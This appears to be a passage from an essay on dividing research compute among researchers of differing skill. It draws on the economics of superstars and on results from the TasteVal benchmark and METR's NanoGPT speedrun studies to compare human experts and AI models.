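The best division gives everyone the same marginal return, *k*. Solving for *c* gives

*c* = (*a* × *q* / *k*)^(1/(1 − *a*))

so compute should be proportional to *q*^(1/(1 − *a*)). Putting this back into the first formula shows that output is proportional to *q*^(1/(1 − *a*)) as well.

With *a* = 0.5, a researcher twice as skilled as a colleague should get 2² = 4 times the compute and will produce 2 × √4 = 4 times as much. With *a* = 0.7, the exponent is about 3.3, and both ratios rise to about 10.

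| *a* | Ratio of compute and of output if 10% more skilled | If 50% more skilled | If twice as skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |

The division of compute affects output less than these ratios suggest. If a lab has 10,000 GPU-hours for two researchers, one twice as skilled as the other, and *a* = 0.5, the best division is 8,000 and 2,000, but it produces only about 5% more than an even split. Dividing the hours two to one instead of four to one would reduce output by about 1%.

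This reasoning comes from the economics of firms. In *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, Lucas (1978) studied how an economy divides workers and other resources among managers who differ in talent. Better managers run larger firms, but nobody runs everything, because returns diminish as a manager's span of control grows. The economist Luis Garicano (2023) uses the theory to explain why Elon Musk controls so many resources and earns so much. In a 1982 paper on hierarchies, Sherwin Rosen likewise concluded that firm size rises more than proportionately with a manager's ability, so firm size and pay are more skewed than ability.

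Models of this kind amplify differences in skill but don't explain where the differences come from. Geerolf (2016) objects that Lucas and others explain one heavy-tailed distribution by assuming another. Geerolf's own model needs no such assumption. Managers help workers with problems the workers can't solve, and each manager has limited time. If one team fails on 2% of its problems and another on 1%, the second team's manager can supervise twice as many people. Geerolf shows that with one layer of managers, the share of managers who supervise more than *n* workers falls as 1/*n*² for large *n*.

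### Equal yields for unequal researchers

In the example with 10,000 GPU-hours, the better researcher has four times the compute and four times the results, so both researchers produce the same results per GPU-hour. This is true however large the skill gap, so a lab that allocates compute well can't identify its most skilled researchers by their raw results per GPU-hour. A manager who saw that a star's results per GPU-hour were only average might conclude that the star was ordinary and cut their compute budget, which would lower the lab's output.

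Skill can still be calculated if the manager also knows how quickly returns diminish. Dividing the first formula by *c* and rearranging gives

*q* = yield × *c*^(1 − *a*)

If two researchers have equal yields and the better one has four times the compute, the better one's skill is 4^0.5 = 2 times the other's when *a* is 0.5, but only about 1.5 times when *a* is 0.7. Without an estimate of *a*, the manager knows who is better but not by how much.

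If *a* is the same for everyone, unequal yields show that the lab could divide its compute better by giving more GPU-hours to the people with the highest yields. But *a* may depend on the subject. When marginal returns are equal, someone whose subject has an *a* of 0.3 will have twice the yield of someone whose subject has an *a* of 0.6, and moving compute between them would gain nothing.

### Track records are partly luck

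Managers see past results rather than skill. Suppose that a lab's researchers have all had the same compute so far, and that luck accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of their output. If skill and luck both follow bell curves on this scale, the best estimate of a person's skill lies halfway between the average and their record:

estimated log *q* = average + ½ × (log of record − average)

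Halving a distance on a logarithmic scale means taking the square root of a ratio, so a researcher with four times the typical record is probably about twice as skilled as someone with a typical one. With *a* = 0.5, this researcher should get four times as much compute.

A lab that took the record at face value would treat the researcher as four times as skilled and give them 4² = 16 times the compute. The researcher would then produce about 2 × √16 = 8 times as much as the typical colleague, but only half as much per GPU-hour. The lab might take the eightfold output as proof that it was right, even though half of it came from GPU-hours that others would have used better.

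Across a whole lab, this mistake can cancel the entire benefit of looking at track records. Let *r* be a person's record relative to the typical one, and let the lab give out compute in proportion to *r*^*k*, where a larger *k* favors good records more strongly. If log *r* follows a bell curve with variance *V*, the average output per person is proportional to

exp(½*V* × [(½ + *ak*)² − *ak*²])

When everyone gets the same compute, *k* is 0 and the square bracket equals ¼. A lab that takes records at face value sets *k* = 1/(1 − *a*), and the bracket is again ¼ for any *a*. So if records are half luck, this lab does no better than one that gives everyone equal credits, as Google Brain did, and it does worse if they are more than half luck.

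Discounting records properly means setting *k* to half that value, which raises the bracket to ¼/(1 − *a*). If records are as unequal as output in the Polish data and *a* = 0.5, the lab would get about 19% more results than from equal budgets.

Luck averages out over longer records. If one year's record is half luck, the average of three independent years is a quarter luck. *Performance, career dynamics, and span of control* (2019) extends the theory of managers in this direction by letting a firm's belief about a manager's ability change over their career.

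### Compute for the unproven

New researchers have no record, so the best estimate of their skill is the average for people like them. That alone justifies giving them some compute. Another reason is that their first projects show the lab who is good, and it can use this information for years.

In *Superstars and mediocrities*, Terviö (2009) argues that employers try too few newcomers, keeping experienced people of mediocre ability over novices who are worse on average but might turn out to be outstanding. The problem is worst when talent is hard to judge in advance and other production costs are high. Both conditions seem to apply to AI research, where a first project may need thousands of GPU-hours.

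*Superstars and Mediocrities* (Autor, 2026) gives an example about film stars. Talent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, nobody knows an actor's talent until their first film, and a career lasts up to 16 films. A novice's film scores 50 on average. Studios therefore keep every actor who scores at least 50, so experienced actors average 75. Novices appear in about 12% of films, and the average film scores 72.

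Autor then supposes that novices can pay $1.5 million to appear in their first film. Studios can afford to try more novices and keep only those who score 80 or above. Novices appear in 25% of films and still score 50 on average, but experienced actors average 90, so the average film scores 80. The best actor's pay falls from $4 million a film to $1 million. High pay can therefore be a sign that employers have tested too few people, rather than that talent is rare.

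The example probably overstates how much compute a lab should spend on newcomers, because it assumes that one film reveals an actor's talent perfectly, while one project reveals much less about a researcher. The lab also pays for the project, and a rival can hire the researcher once the results are known. If a lab expects to lose the stars it discovers, it has less reason to look for them.

### Are professors' budgets in the right place?

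In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) tried to measure how far the actual division of research funding is from the best one. They used a survey that asked 4,003 American professors how much salary they would give up for another $250,000 or $1 million in research funding over five years, or for less administrative work. The median professor would give up about 10 cents of salary for each dollar of funding. In their model, professors who expect to do more with funding would give up more salary for it, after accounting for their other preferences.

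From these answers, Bertolotti and colleagues estimated how much each professor expected to produce from the same money and time. Within broad fields, the professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. Among more similar professors, the ratio was about 29. Differences in productivity accounted for 46% of the variance in log output.

More productive professors tended to have more money, but many budgets were far from ideal. A professor's actual and ideal funding differed by about $70,000 a year on average, compared with an average budget of $147,100. Bertolotti and colleagues calculated that reallocating funding and administrative duties within fields could raise total output by about 160%, which they regard as a plausible upper bound. The ideal budgets varied slightly less than the actual ones, so the gain came from giving money to different people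 rather than from concentrating it further.

Professors with strong publication and grant records had somewhat more than their ideal share. A one-standard-deviation increase in these measures was associated with an excess of roughly 5% to 10% of the average budget or research time. Funders who give records too much weight would produce this pattern, but the effect is small. Records and other visible characteristics explained very little of who had too much or too little, so funders could not fix the problem just by giving publication lists less weight.

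The 160% gain is much larger than the 5% in the two-person example mostly because skill varies more widely. If skill follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a 90–10 ratio of 29, the square-root formula implies that the ideal division of the budget produces about 2.4 times as much as an equal division. Researchers at a leading AI lab probably vary much less in skill than American professors do, so a lab would gain less.

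These estimates depend on what professors believe about themselves. *Where do I stand?* (2021) studied an Italian program that offered €3,000 grants to the most productive applicants, and found that many productive researchers didn't apply while many unproductive ones did. The productive ones underestimated their rank. The survey's answers were also hypothetical, and Bertolotti and colleagues could not distinguish fixed ability from cumulative advantage.

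### The superstar effect

Pay is another possible measure of skill, because employers have a strong reason to judge skill correctly. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts annual pay at around $50,000 for a postdoc and over $30 million for the most sought-after researchers at leading labs. These top researchers also earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues.

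The largest figures are disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his employees $100 million packages (Fortune, 2025). *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports a Meta spokesperson's reply that people had misrepresented the company's pay. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Meta agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, $200 million over several years.

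In 1981, Rosen explained how small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay, which economists call the superstar effect. For this to happen, one person's work must reach a very large market. Lesser talent must also be unable to easily replace greater talent, as the Minneapolis Fed explains in its summary of Rosen's theory, so that a larger number of less able people are a poor substitute for a better one. Epoch AI's example is the 100-meter final at the 2012 Olympics, where Usain Bolt finished 0.12 seconds ahead of a runner few people remember.

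AI research meets the first condition because a company can use one improvement in every model it trains and for every user it serves. If hiring one researcher instead of the next best candidate made all of OpenAI's $5 billion of research and development compute 1% more effective, the difference would be worth about $50 million a year. If the researcher's ideas affected only a tenth of that compute, the difference would be worth $5 million a year.

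The same 1% would be worth only about $2 million to Z.ai, because its budget is much smaller. Autor's lectures describe this as an assignment problem. The employer with the most resources gains most from a better worker and can outbid the others, so the best people go to the employers with the most resources, and pay becomes more unequal than ability. Consistent with this account, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Because skilled researchers are matched with more compute between companies as well as within them, it is even harder to tell from output alone whether someone has more skill or more compute.

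### Why more people may not replace a star

For the second condition, Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a merely very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they all find the same two insights. The superstar gets only 50% more insights, but the lab can't buy the third one from anyone else.

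This depends on the very good researchers thinking alike. If each had an independent 20% chance of learning something from each experiment, two of them together would on average get insights from 3.6 of the ten, more than the star does alone. A lab whose researchers have different backgrounds and ideas may therefore need stars less than a lab whose researchers think alike does.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a more general version. They designed the model to compare human researchers with AI agents, and Epoch AI applies its logic to researchers of equal quality. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them, while an agent can reach only a share *λ*, the low ones. Each searcher finds apples at a rate proportional to how many reachable ones remain:

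apples remaining = *λ* × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

Here *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples.

The same equation can describe a star and ordinary researchers. Suppose ordinary researchers can reach 80% of the apples and the star can reach all of them. Each person finds half of the remaining apples they can reach, so the star is no faster than anyone else.

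| Ordinary researchers already at work | Apples one more ordinary researcher would add | Apples the star would add | Star's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 1.25× |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 1.5× |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 2× |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 3× |
| 4 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 5× |

Working alone, the star would find only 25% more than an ordinary researcher. But a lab that already has four ordinary researchers would gain five times as much from hiring the star as from hiring a fifth ordinary researcher. A test that gave everyone a fresh problem would measure the 25% gap, not the fivefold gap that an employer would care about when deciding what to pay.

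Cunningham and Shetty cite the Muon training algorithm, which came from original research, as a deep improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, and lowering a single setting from 30 to 15 as a shallow one. They acknowledge that their model leaves out important things, including that people can search where others haven't looked and that one deep discovery often makes many easy ones possible. The model also ignores limits on compute. The star's advantage would shrink if ordinary researchers divided the search among themselves, or if deep improvements took many more GPU-hours to find.

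In this model, another star researcher adds little to a lab that already has several people who can reach the whole tree, and Epoch AI notes that this would lower stars' pay. Very high salaries therefore require star researchers to be scarce as well as good.

### From pay back to skill

Epoch AI concludes that a hundredfold gap in pay need not reflect a hundredfold gap in skill. The formula for dividing compute gives a rough idea of how much smaller the skill gap could be. Suppose researchers rented their own GPU-hours at the price that equalizes everyone's marginal return. They would pay a share *a* of their output in rent and keep the rest, so income would rise with skill as steeply as output does. A hundredfold pay gap would then correspond to a skill gap of 100^(1 − *a*), which is tenfold if *a* is 0.5 and about fourfold if it is 0.7. For a tenfold pay gap between colleagues, the skill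 gap would be about 3.2-fold or twofold, respectively.

Researchers don't rent their own chips. Economists also disagree about how much of the superstar effect comes from small differences in skill. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) shows that pay can be highly unequal in markets without Rosen's special conditions, and that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) notes that there is no agreement on how talent relates to success in the arts. We can't tell from pay whether the best AI researchers are slightly or vastly better than their colleagues.

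Pay may also reward things other than research skill. Many highly paid researchers manage teams. Someone who helps 50 colleagues get 2% more from their experiments adds as much as one extra researcher with a full share of compute, even if they run none themselves. Epoch AI adds that companies may misjudge how much researcher quality matters, and that competition between labs could push pay above what the work is worth to society.

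Trade secrets make yield especially hard to measure. A researcher who changes companies knows which compute-heavy experiments worked at the last one and which failed. If those experiments used a million GPU-hours, the new employer may benefit from the results without running them. The newcomer would then seem to produce far more per GPU-hour than colleagues with equally good taste, until the knowledge spread through the lab or went out of date. An employer could test for this by checking whether the newcomer's advantage lasts, since an advantage from secrets, unlike one from skill, should fade within a year or two.

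## Tests that hold compute fixed

The most direct way to compare researchers' yields is to give everyone the same problem and the same number of GPU-hours. TasteVal does this with 24 human experts and 20 AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn built it to compare the models with the people, but because everyone had equal compute, it is also useful for comparing the experts with each other.

### How TasteVal works

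The test has eight tasks on subjects such as choosing training data, training small language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no company can train a model on the answers. They also chose problems where the best possible score is far above what an expert can reach, so an exceptional researcher could still outscore the others.

The person or AI model taking the test, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and what the results mean, but never writes code. A separate AI, the Coder, runs each experiment on a single H100 and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it may not suggest ideas or fill gaps in a vague description. If a description leaves out something important, the Researcher has to rewrite it.

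Everyone therefore has equally good programming help, which matters because tools alone can make one researcher look better than another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave people eight hours to speed up a training script and randomly assigned each person one of two AI models to help. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Anyone who ignored the tools might have credited this 1.8-fold difference in speed to the people.

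Separating the two roles could also disadvantage Researchers, because they see only reports, not the code. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 with the roles separated, so the separation made no clear difference.

Each Researcher gets 40 GPU-hours and up to 120 hours of real time. GPU time counts only while the chip is busy, so thinking doesn't use up GPU-hours. The Researcher can see each solution's score on one set of data, but the final score comes from a second, hidden set, so fitting the quirks of the visible data doesn't help.

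The experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

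### Measuring skill in GPU-hours

Jaffe and Sherburn rescale the scores on each task so that a crude solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. In their example, the expert reaches 1 after using all 40 GPU-hours. A model reaches 1 after 20 GPU-hours and finishes at 1.5. Since the two finish at different scores, the comparison uses the lower one:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach 1 ÷ model's GPU-hours to reach 1 = 40 ÷ 20 = 2

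The output multiplier, which they call the performance multiplier, compares the final scores and is 1.5.

If the model is weaker than the expert baseline, the calculation uses the model's final score instead. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a compute multiplier of 0.07, which means the expert baseline needed about 7% of the budget, or 2.8 GPU-hours, to reach the score that o1 reached in 40 GPU-hours.

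Once a model passes the expert's final score, further improvement no longer affects the compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and convert the result into human terms using models that can be compared with both Opus 5.0 and the expert. The conversion is rough because the ratio between two reference points can vary by up to a factor of nine across tasks.

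| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Output multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

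Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, and did so at an average cost of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's compute multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. A researcher's taste may also be excellent for one kind of problem and ordinary for another, so a single multiplier for each person could leave out most of what a manager needs to know.

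### Less than half the compute, but only 14% better

Opus 5.5 appears more than twice as good as the experts by one measure and slightly better by the other. Both can be true because scores rise quickly at first and then level off. If the averages described a single run, Opus 5.5 would reach the expert's final score after 40 ÷ 2.3 = 17.4 GPU-hours, then improve on it by 14% in the remaining 22.6 GPU-hours.

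Under a power law, multiplying compute by *m* multiplies output by *m*^*a*. Setting 2.3^*a* equal to 1.14 gives an *a* of about 0.16, so doubling the compute would raise the score by only about 12%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra give 0.26, so the 0.16 is a rough estimate. For two much weaker models, GPT-5 and GPT-4, the same calculation gives 0.30 and 0.43, which suggests that returns are steeper at lower scores.

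The 14% also depends on which solution counts as zero. Suppose the score is a model's prediction error, which is 4.0 for the crude solution and 3.0 for the expert's. An output multiplier of 1.14 then means an error of 2.86. The improvement over the crude solution is 14% larger than the expert's, but the error is only about 5% lower.

The multiplier a lab should use depends on what else it could do with the GPU-hours. If it has only one problem and wants the best possible solution, Opus 5.5's advantage is 14%. If it has many similar problems and needs only an expert-level solution to each, a researcher with a compute multiplier of 2.3 could solve 2.3 times as many with the same compute.

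The same distinction affects how a lab should divide its compute. With an *a* of 0.16, the formula for dividing a fixed budget gives someone with an output multiplier of 1.14 only about 17% more compute than a colleague, assuming each person keeps working on one problem. A researcher who can move to a new problem whenever progress slows has a higher *a*, so a lab can more easily justify giving its best people much larger budgets when they have several good problems waiting.

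### More thinking, hidden scores and smaller budgets

Opus 5.0 got more from each GPU-hour when it thought more. Its compute multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to keep thinking during each experiment until the experiment ended or the model had written 200,000 tokens. On six of the tasks, this raised its compute efficiency by another factor of 1.38 and total cost by 53%, although the margin of error for the efficiency gain (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. The model often predicted results before they arrived, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the literature more widely.

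The same model's compute multiplier more than doubled between low and maximum effort. Likewise, a person who manages four projects may have a lower yield than an equally able colleague who works on one. Extra compute can also lower someone's yield by leaving them less time to think about each GPU-hour. An employer who saw only results and GPU-hours might mistake either effect for a lack of taste.

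Researchers also need to know whether they are making progress, and TasteVal normally provides an accurate score. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions in which the Researcher knew that someone would score the solution but not how. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

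Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the scorers would use. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data for testing, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Designing a good measure of progress may therefore be an important part of taste that the main test leaves out. The human baseline came from people who could see their scores, so it does not show whether hiding the scores would hurt experts as much as it hurt the models.

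The size of the budget made less difference. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if every run had ended early. For cutoffs between 10 and 40 GPU-hours, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4, and Fable 5.1's between 1.6 and 2.0. We would expect this if skill multiplies compute, because the compute multiplier would then be the same at every budget. If skill multiplied output instead, and scores leveled off faster than a power law, weaker researchers would need more and more compute to catch up, so the compute multiplier would grow with the budget.

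But 10 to 40 GPU-hours is a narrow range, and every Researcher had planned for 40. Someone who knew they had only 10 might have skipped the groundwork and tried the most promising idea immediately. The order can also reverse at larger budgets, in which case no single multiplier could describe the difference in skill. METR (2026) notes that in two earlier tests, RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025), AI agents outperformed people on small budgets and fell behind on large ones.

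### How much the experts differed

Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in performance among the human experts, but they do not calculate one expert's compute multiplier relative to another's. Such a number would still mix skill with luck, because each of the 24 experts made only one attempt and nobody knows how differently the same person would have done on a second.

Suppose that the three experts on a task are equally skilled and that only luck makes their compute efficiency vary. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two, the best of the three attempts would be on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. It would look 2^0.85 = 1.8 times as efficient as a typical attempt. The gap between the best and the worst would average 1.7 standard deviations, a factor of about 3.2. A threefold gap between experts on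 the same task could therefore appear without any difference in skill.

If skill and luck each accounted for half of the variance, the best expert would still look 1.8 times as efficient as a typical one. But on average, skill would account for a factor of only about 1.3, the square root of 1.8.

Using the best attempt as the baseline also makes the models' results look worse than they would against a typical expert. If the typical expert is 1.8 times less efficient than the baseline, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 against the baseline becomes about 4.1 against the typical expert. The baseline may even be stronger than any single attempt, because the detailed method uses the least compute that any run in a reference group needed to reach each score. It could therefore combine one expert's fast start with another's strong finish.

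The AI runs can be used to estimate how much luck affects results. Each model attempted every task six times, and differences between its attempts at the same task cannot come from differences in ability. Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated how well a model does when they launch one, two or three runs and keep the run with the best visible score. If the best of three runs had a compute multiplier 1.5 times that of a single run, picking the best of three equally skilled experts could produce a similar advantage. This would be only a rough guide, because people may be more or less consistent than a model.

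Some of the luck comes from the experiments, because training the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different scores. In a related test of whether models can predict results, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each. Scores varied between repeats by about a fifth as much as they typically changed from one experiment to the next. That variation is small enough for a careful researcher to make steady progress. It does not include luck in which idea a researcher tries first, which could be much larger.

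A lab could separate skill from luck by giving each person several tasks. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores from a single attempt, it would account for a fifth of the variance in averages of four. Giving 24 people four tasks each would take 96 attempts and 3,840 GPU-hours, which would cost about $10,500 at October's rental price. At TasteVal's average cost per expert attempt, the whole test would cost about $876,000, nearly all of it for people's time. That is a small sum for a company that spends billions on research compute, and the test would provide direct evidence on whether the company's largest budgets go to the people with the highest yields.

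### What the strongest experts did

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the human experts with the strongest attempts began by measuring how much the score varied when they changed nothing. They then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

To see why this saves compute, suppose a researcher tries 20 changes that have no effect. The best of the 20 will, on average, score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean by luck. A researcher who spent the first few GPU-hours measuring the standard deviation will suspect that the gain is luck, but one who didn't may adopt the change, build on it, and waste the rest of the budget.

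Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made this mistake when METR had them work on the NanoGPT speedrun. Their recorded times improved as they worked, but the improvement was gone when METR timed their final code again.

The experts also gave up on weak ideas sooner. In the best attempts, they canceled an average of 5.4 experiments, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Fable 5.1. If an experiment needs four GPU-hours and the first hour shows that it will fail, canceling it saves three. All the experts asked about the Coder's progress while waiting, a median of 28 times per attempt, whereas almost a third of the AI runs never asked.

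The number of experiments is a misleading measure of efficiency because one experiment can contain one training run or many. Experts usually changed one thing per experiment, which makes it easier to tell what caused a result, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment. The best human attempts proposed about 49 experiments each and Opus 5.5 about 24, but this doesn't show that Opus 5.5 learned twice as much from each one. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, it carried out about three times as many training runs as when it worked through the Coder, with almost the same result.

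The experts' performance also depended partly on how well they learned to use the test. Monitors rejected an average of 5.6 proposals in each of the best human attempts, usually for being too vague. Across all human attempts, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used no GPU-hours, so the rejections probably had little effect on measured taste, but they took up the experts' time.

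An AI model classified the experts' final solutions and judged that 72% combined existing methods, 20% adjusted a standard method, and 8% changed part of one. It found no inventions among the human solutions or among 540 solutions by AI models. TasteVal therefore compares researchers on how well they choose and combine known ideas. If the most productive researchers owe their lead to rare original ideas, a test in which nobody produces one will understate that lead.

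### The NanoGPT speedrun

Original ideas are more common in the NanoGPT speedrun, which has run for about two years. In an April note, METR (2026) classified the contest's first 77 records. Only one of the first 20 was an invention (the Muon training algorithm), but a third of the later ones were. The rules fix the hardware only for the final run. Contestants may use as much compute as they like to develop a record, so the contest does not hold experiment compute fixed.

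By April 2026, ten of the 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the total improvement in speed, according to METR. This gap depends heavily on when people joined, not only on skill. In the early months, contributors could copy known techniques from published research. METR estimates that a 1% improvement at that stage cost about $200 of labor, compared with about $2,500 after record 19. Someone who joined early could therefore look about 12 times as productive per hour as an equally skilled latecomer.

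METR also interviewed two contributors who together hold 25 records. These 25 are 30% of all the records but brought only 12% of the total improvement. For six of them, the contributors estimated how long the work took:

| Record number | Improvement | Hours of work | Hours per 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
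| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |

The return on an hour of work varied about 14-fold across these records, even though only two people were involved. Some of that variation was luck. The gain in record 38 came from a small change to a setting, which the contributor had found by accident. For record 58, a contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one worked. With so much variation between projects, a few records are weak evidence of whether one contributor is more skilled than another. The data also include only successes, and the hours were reported from memory.

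Both contributors had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But testing an idea in this contest is unusually cheap. By March 2026, a full training run took 1.43 minutes on eight GPUs, or about 0.19 GPU-hours. At October's rental price, $3,000 would pay for more than 5,000 such runs, but fewer than four experiments of the SmolLM3 team's typical size. In a lab where each test takes hundreds of GPU-hours, researchers with just as many ideas could run out of compute before they ran out of ideas.

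AI agents in the same contest made only small gains despite having plenty of compute. METR gave each agent continuous access to 32 H100s and a budget of up to $10,000 for GPU time and model inference. Most agents spent 70% to 90% of their money on experiments. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved the record by about 1.5% and 1%, which METR considers equivalent to one or two human contributions. The more prolific of the two people had set 18 records with about $3,000 of compute.

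If an agent spent $7,000 to $9,000 on experiments for the equivalent of one or two records, the contributor's yield was roughly 20 to 50 times as high. Part of that gap comes from the test's setup, which METR thinks encouraged waste. The contributor also had about 500 hours over a year to think and talk with others, and sometimes used free GPUs. So the comparison shows that yields can differ enormously on one problem, but not how much of the difference is due to taste.

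GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, mostly small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful for other models. Both agents are now out of date. In TasteVal, which limited compute to 40 GPU-hours, Opus 4.8 was roughly level with the human baseline, and Opus 5.5 was ahead of people at every budget on the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted total spending.

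### What a small test leaves out

TasteVal's tasks use much less compute than the work they are meant to represent. The experts typically worked 67 hours on a task with 40 GPU-hours, which is 0.6 GPU-hours per hour of work. An equal share of OpenAI's research compute is roughly estimated at 3.3 million GPU-hours a year per researcher, or about 1,650 per hour of work. A researcher with that much compute has to decide which of many experiments to run at the same time and whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one, and TasteVal tests neither decision.

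Jaffe and Sherburn agree that the small scale may make the models look better than they would in a leading lab. They also think the test may underestimate how fast models are improving, because models may be getting better at running experiments in parallel faster than at running them one after another. The scale could also affect comparisons between people, in either direction. Someone who learns well from each result has an advantage when experiments run one at a time, but might lose it to a colleague who is better at planning a hundred at once.

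Another objection is that real research is messier. TasteVal's problems require no teamwork and have clear scores that usually take less than ten minutes to calculate. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their tasks an average of 7.5 on a 16-point messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR tasks. But they did the rating themselves, and they acknowledge that the features their tasks lack are among the most important in leading labs. The versions with hidden scores address only one of those features.

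TasteVal also assigns everyone a problem, so it does not measure whether a researcher would have chosen a good one. It tests what *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* calls tactical taste and leaves out strategic taste. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this, and say that if models are improving more slowly at choosing problems, forecasts based on their results will be too fast.

Two recent tests suggest that being good at one of the two skills doesn't guarantee being good at the other. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to propose research using only literature available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers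 in the same four areas published in 2026. The models identified similar broad directions, but their specific approaches fell far short.

Matching what people published is an imperfect test of judgment, since a proposal that nobody pursued may have been better. But the choice of problem can easily outweigh everything TasteVal measures. Suppose two problems would each take an ordinary researcher 10,000 GPU-hours. Solving the first would save a lab 1% of its compute, and solving the second would save 10%. A researcher with a compute multiplier of 2.3 solves the first in about 4,300 GPU-hours, while a colleague with a multiplier of 1 needs the full 10,000 to solve the second. The colleague still saves more than four times as much compute for each GPU-hour spent on the research.

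## Whether experts can tell in advance which experiments will pay off

A researcher with good taste should be able to pick better experiments in advance. Several studies have tested this by asking experts which ideas will work, or which are best, and comparing their answers with the results or with other experts' answers. The experts often did little better than chance. But when ideas differ greatly in value, even a weak ability to predict which are better can considerably increase the yield from experiments.

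### What weak foresight is worth

Suppose that the logarithm of an idea's value follows a bell curve, and that an expert's estimates have a correlation of *r* with the true values. When the expert compares two random ideas, the chance of picking the better one is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the angle in radians. When the expert picks the most promising of several ideas, the average gain, measured in logarithms, is a share *r* of the gain from always finding the best one. The table shows the result of choosing from ten ideas if one standard deviation is a threefold difference in value.

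| Correlation *r* | Pairs judged correctly | Value of the chosen idea, compared with a typical one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0× |
| 0.1 | 53% | 1.2× |
| 0.3 | 60% | 1.7× |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.3× |
| 0.7 | 75% | 3.3× |
| 1 | 100% | 5.4× |

Someone who picks the better of two ideas only 60% of the time would choose ideas worth 1.7 times as much as a typical one. If every experiment takes the same resources, their experiments would yield about 1.7 times as much as those of a colleague who picks at random.

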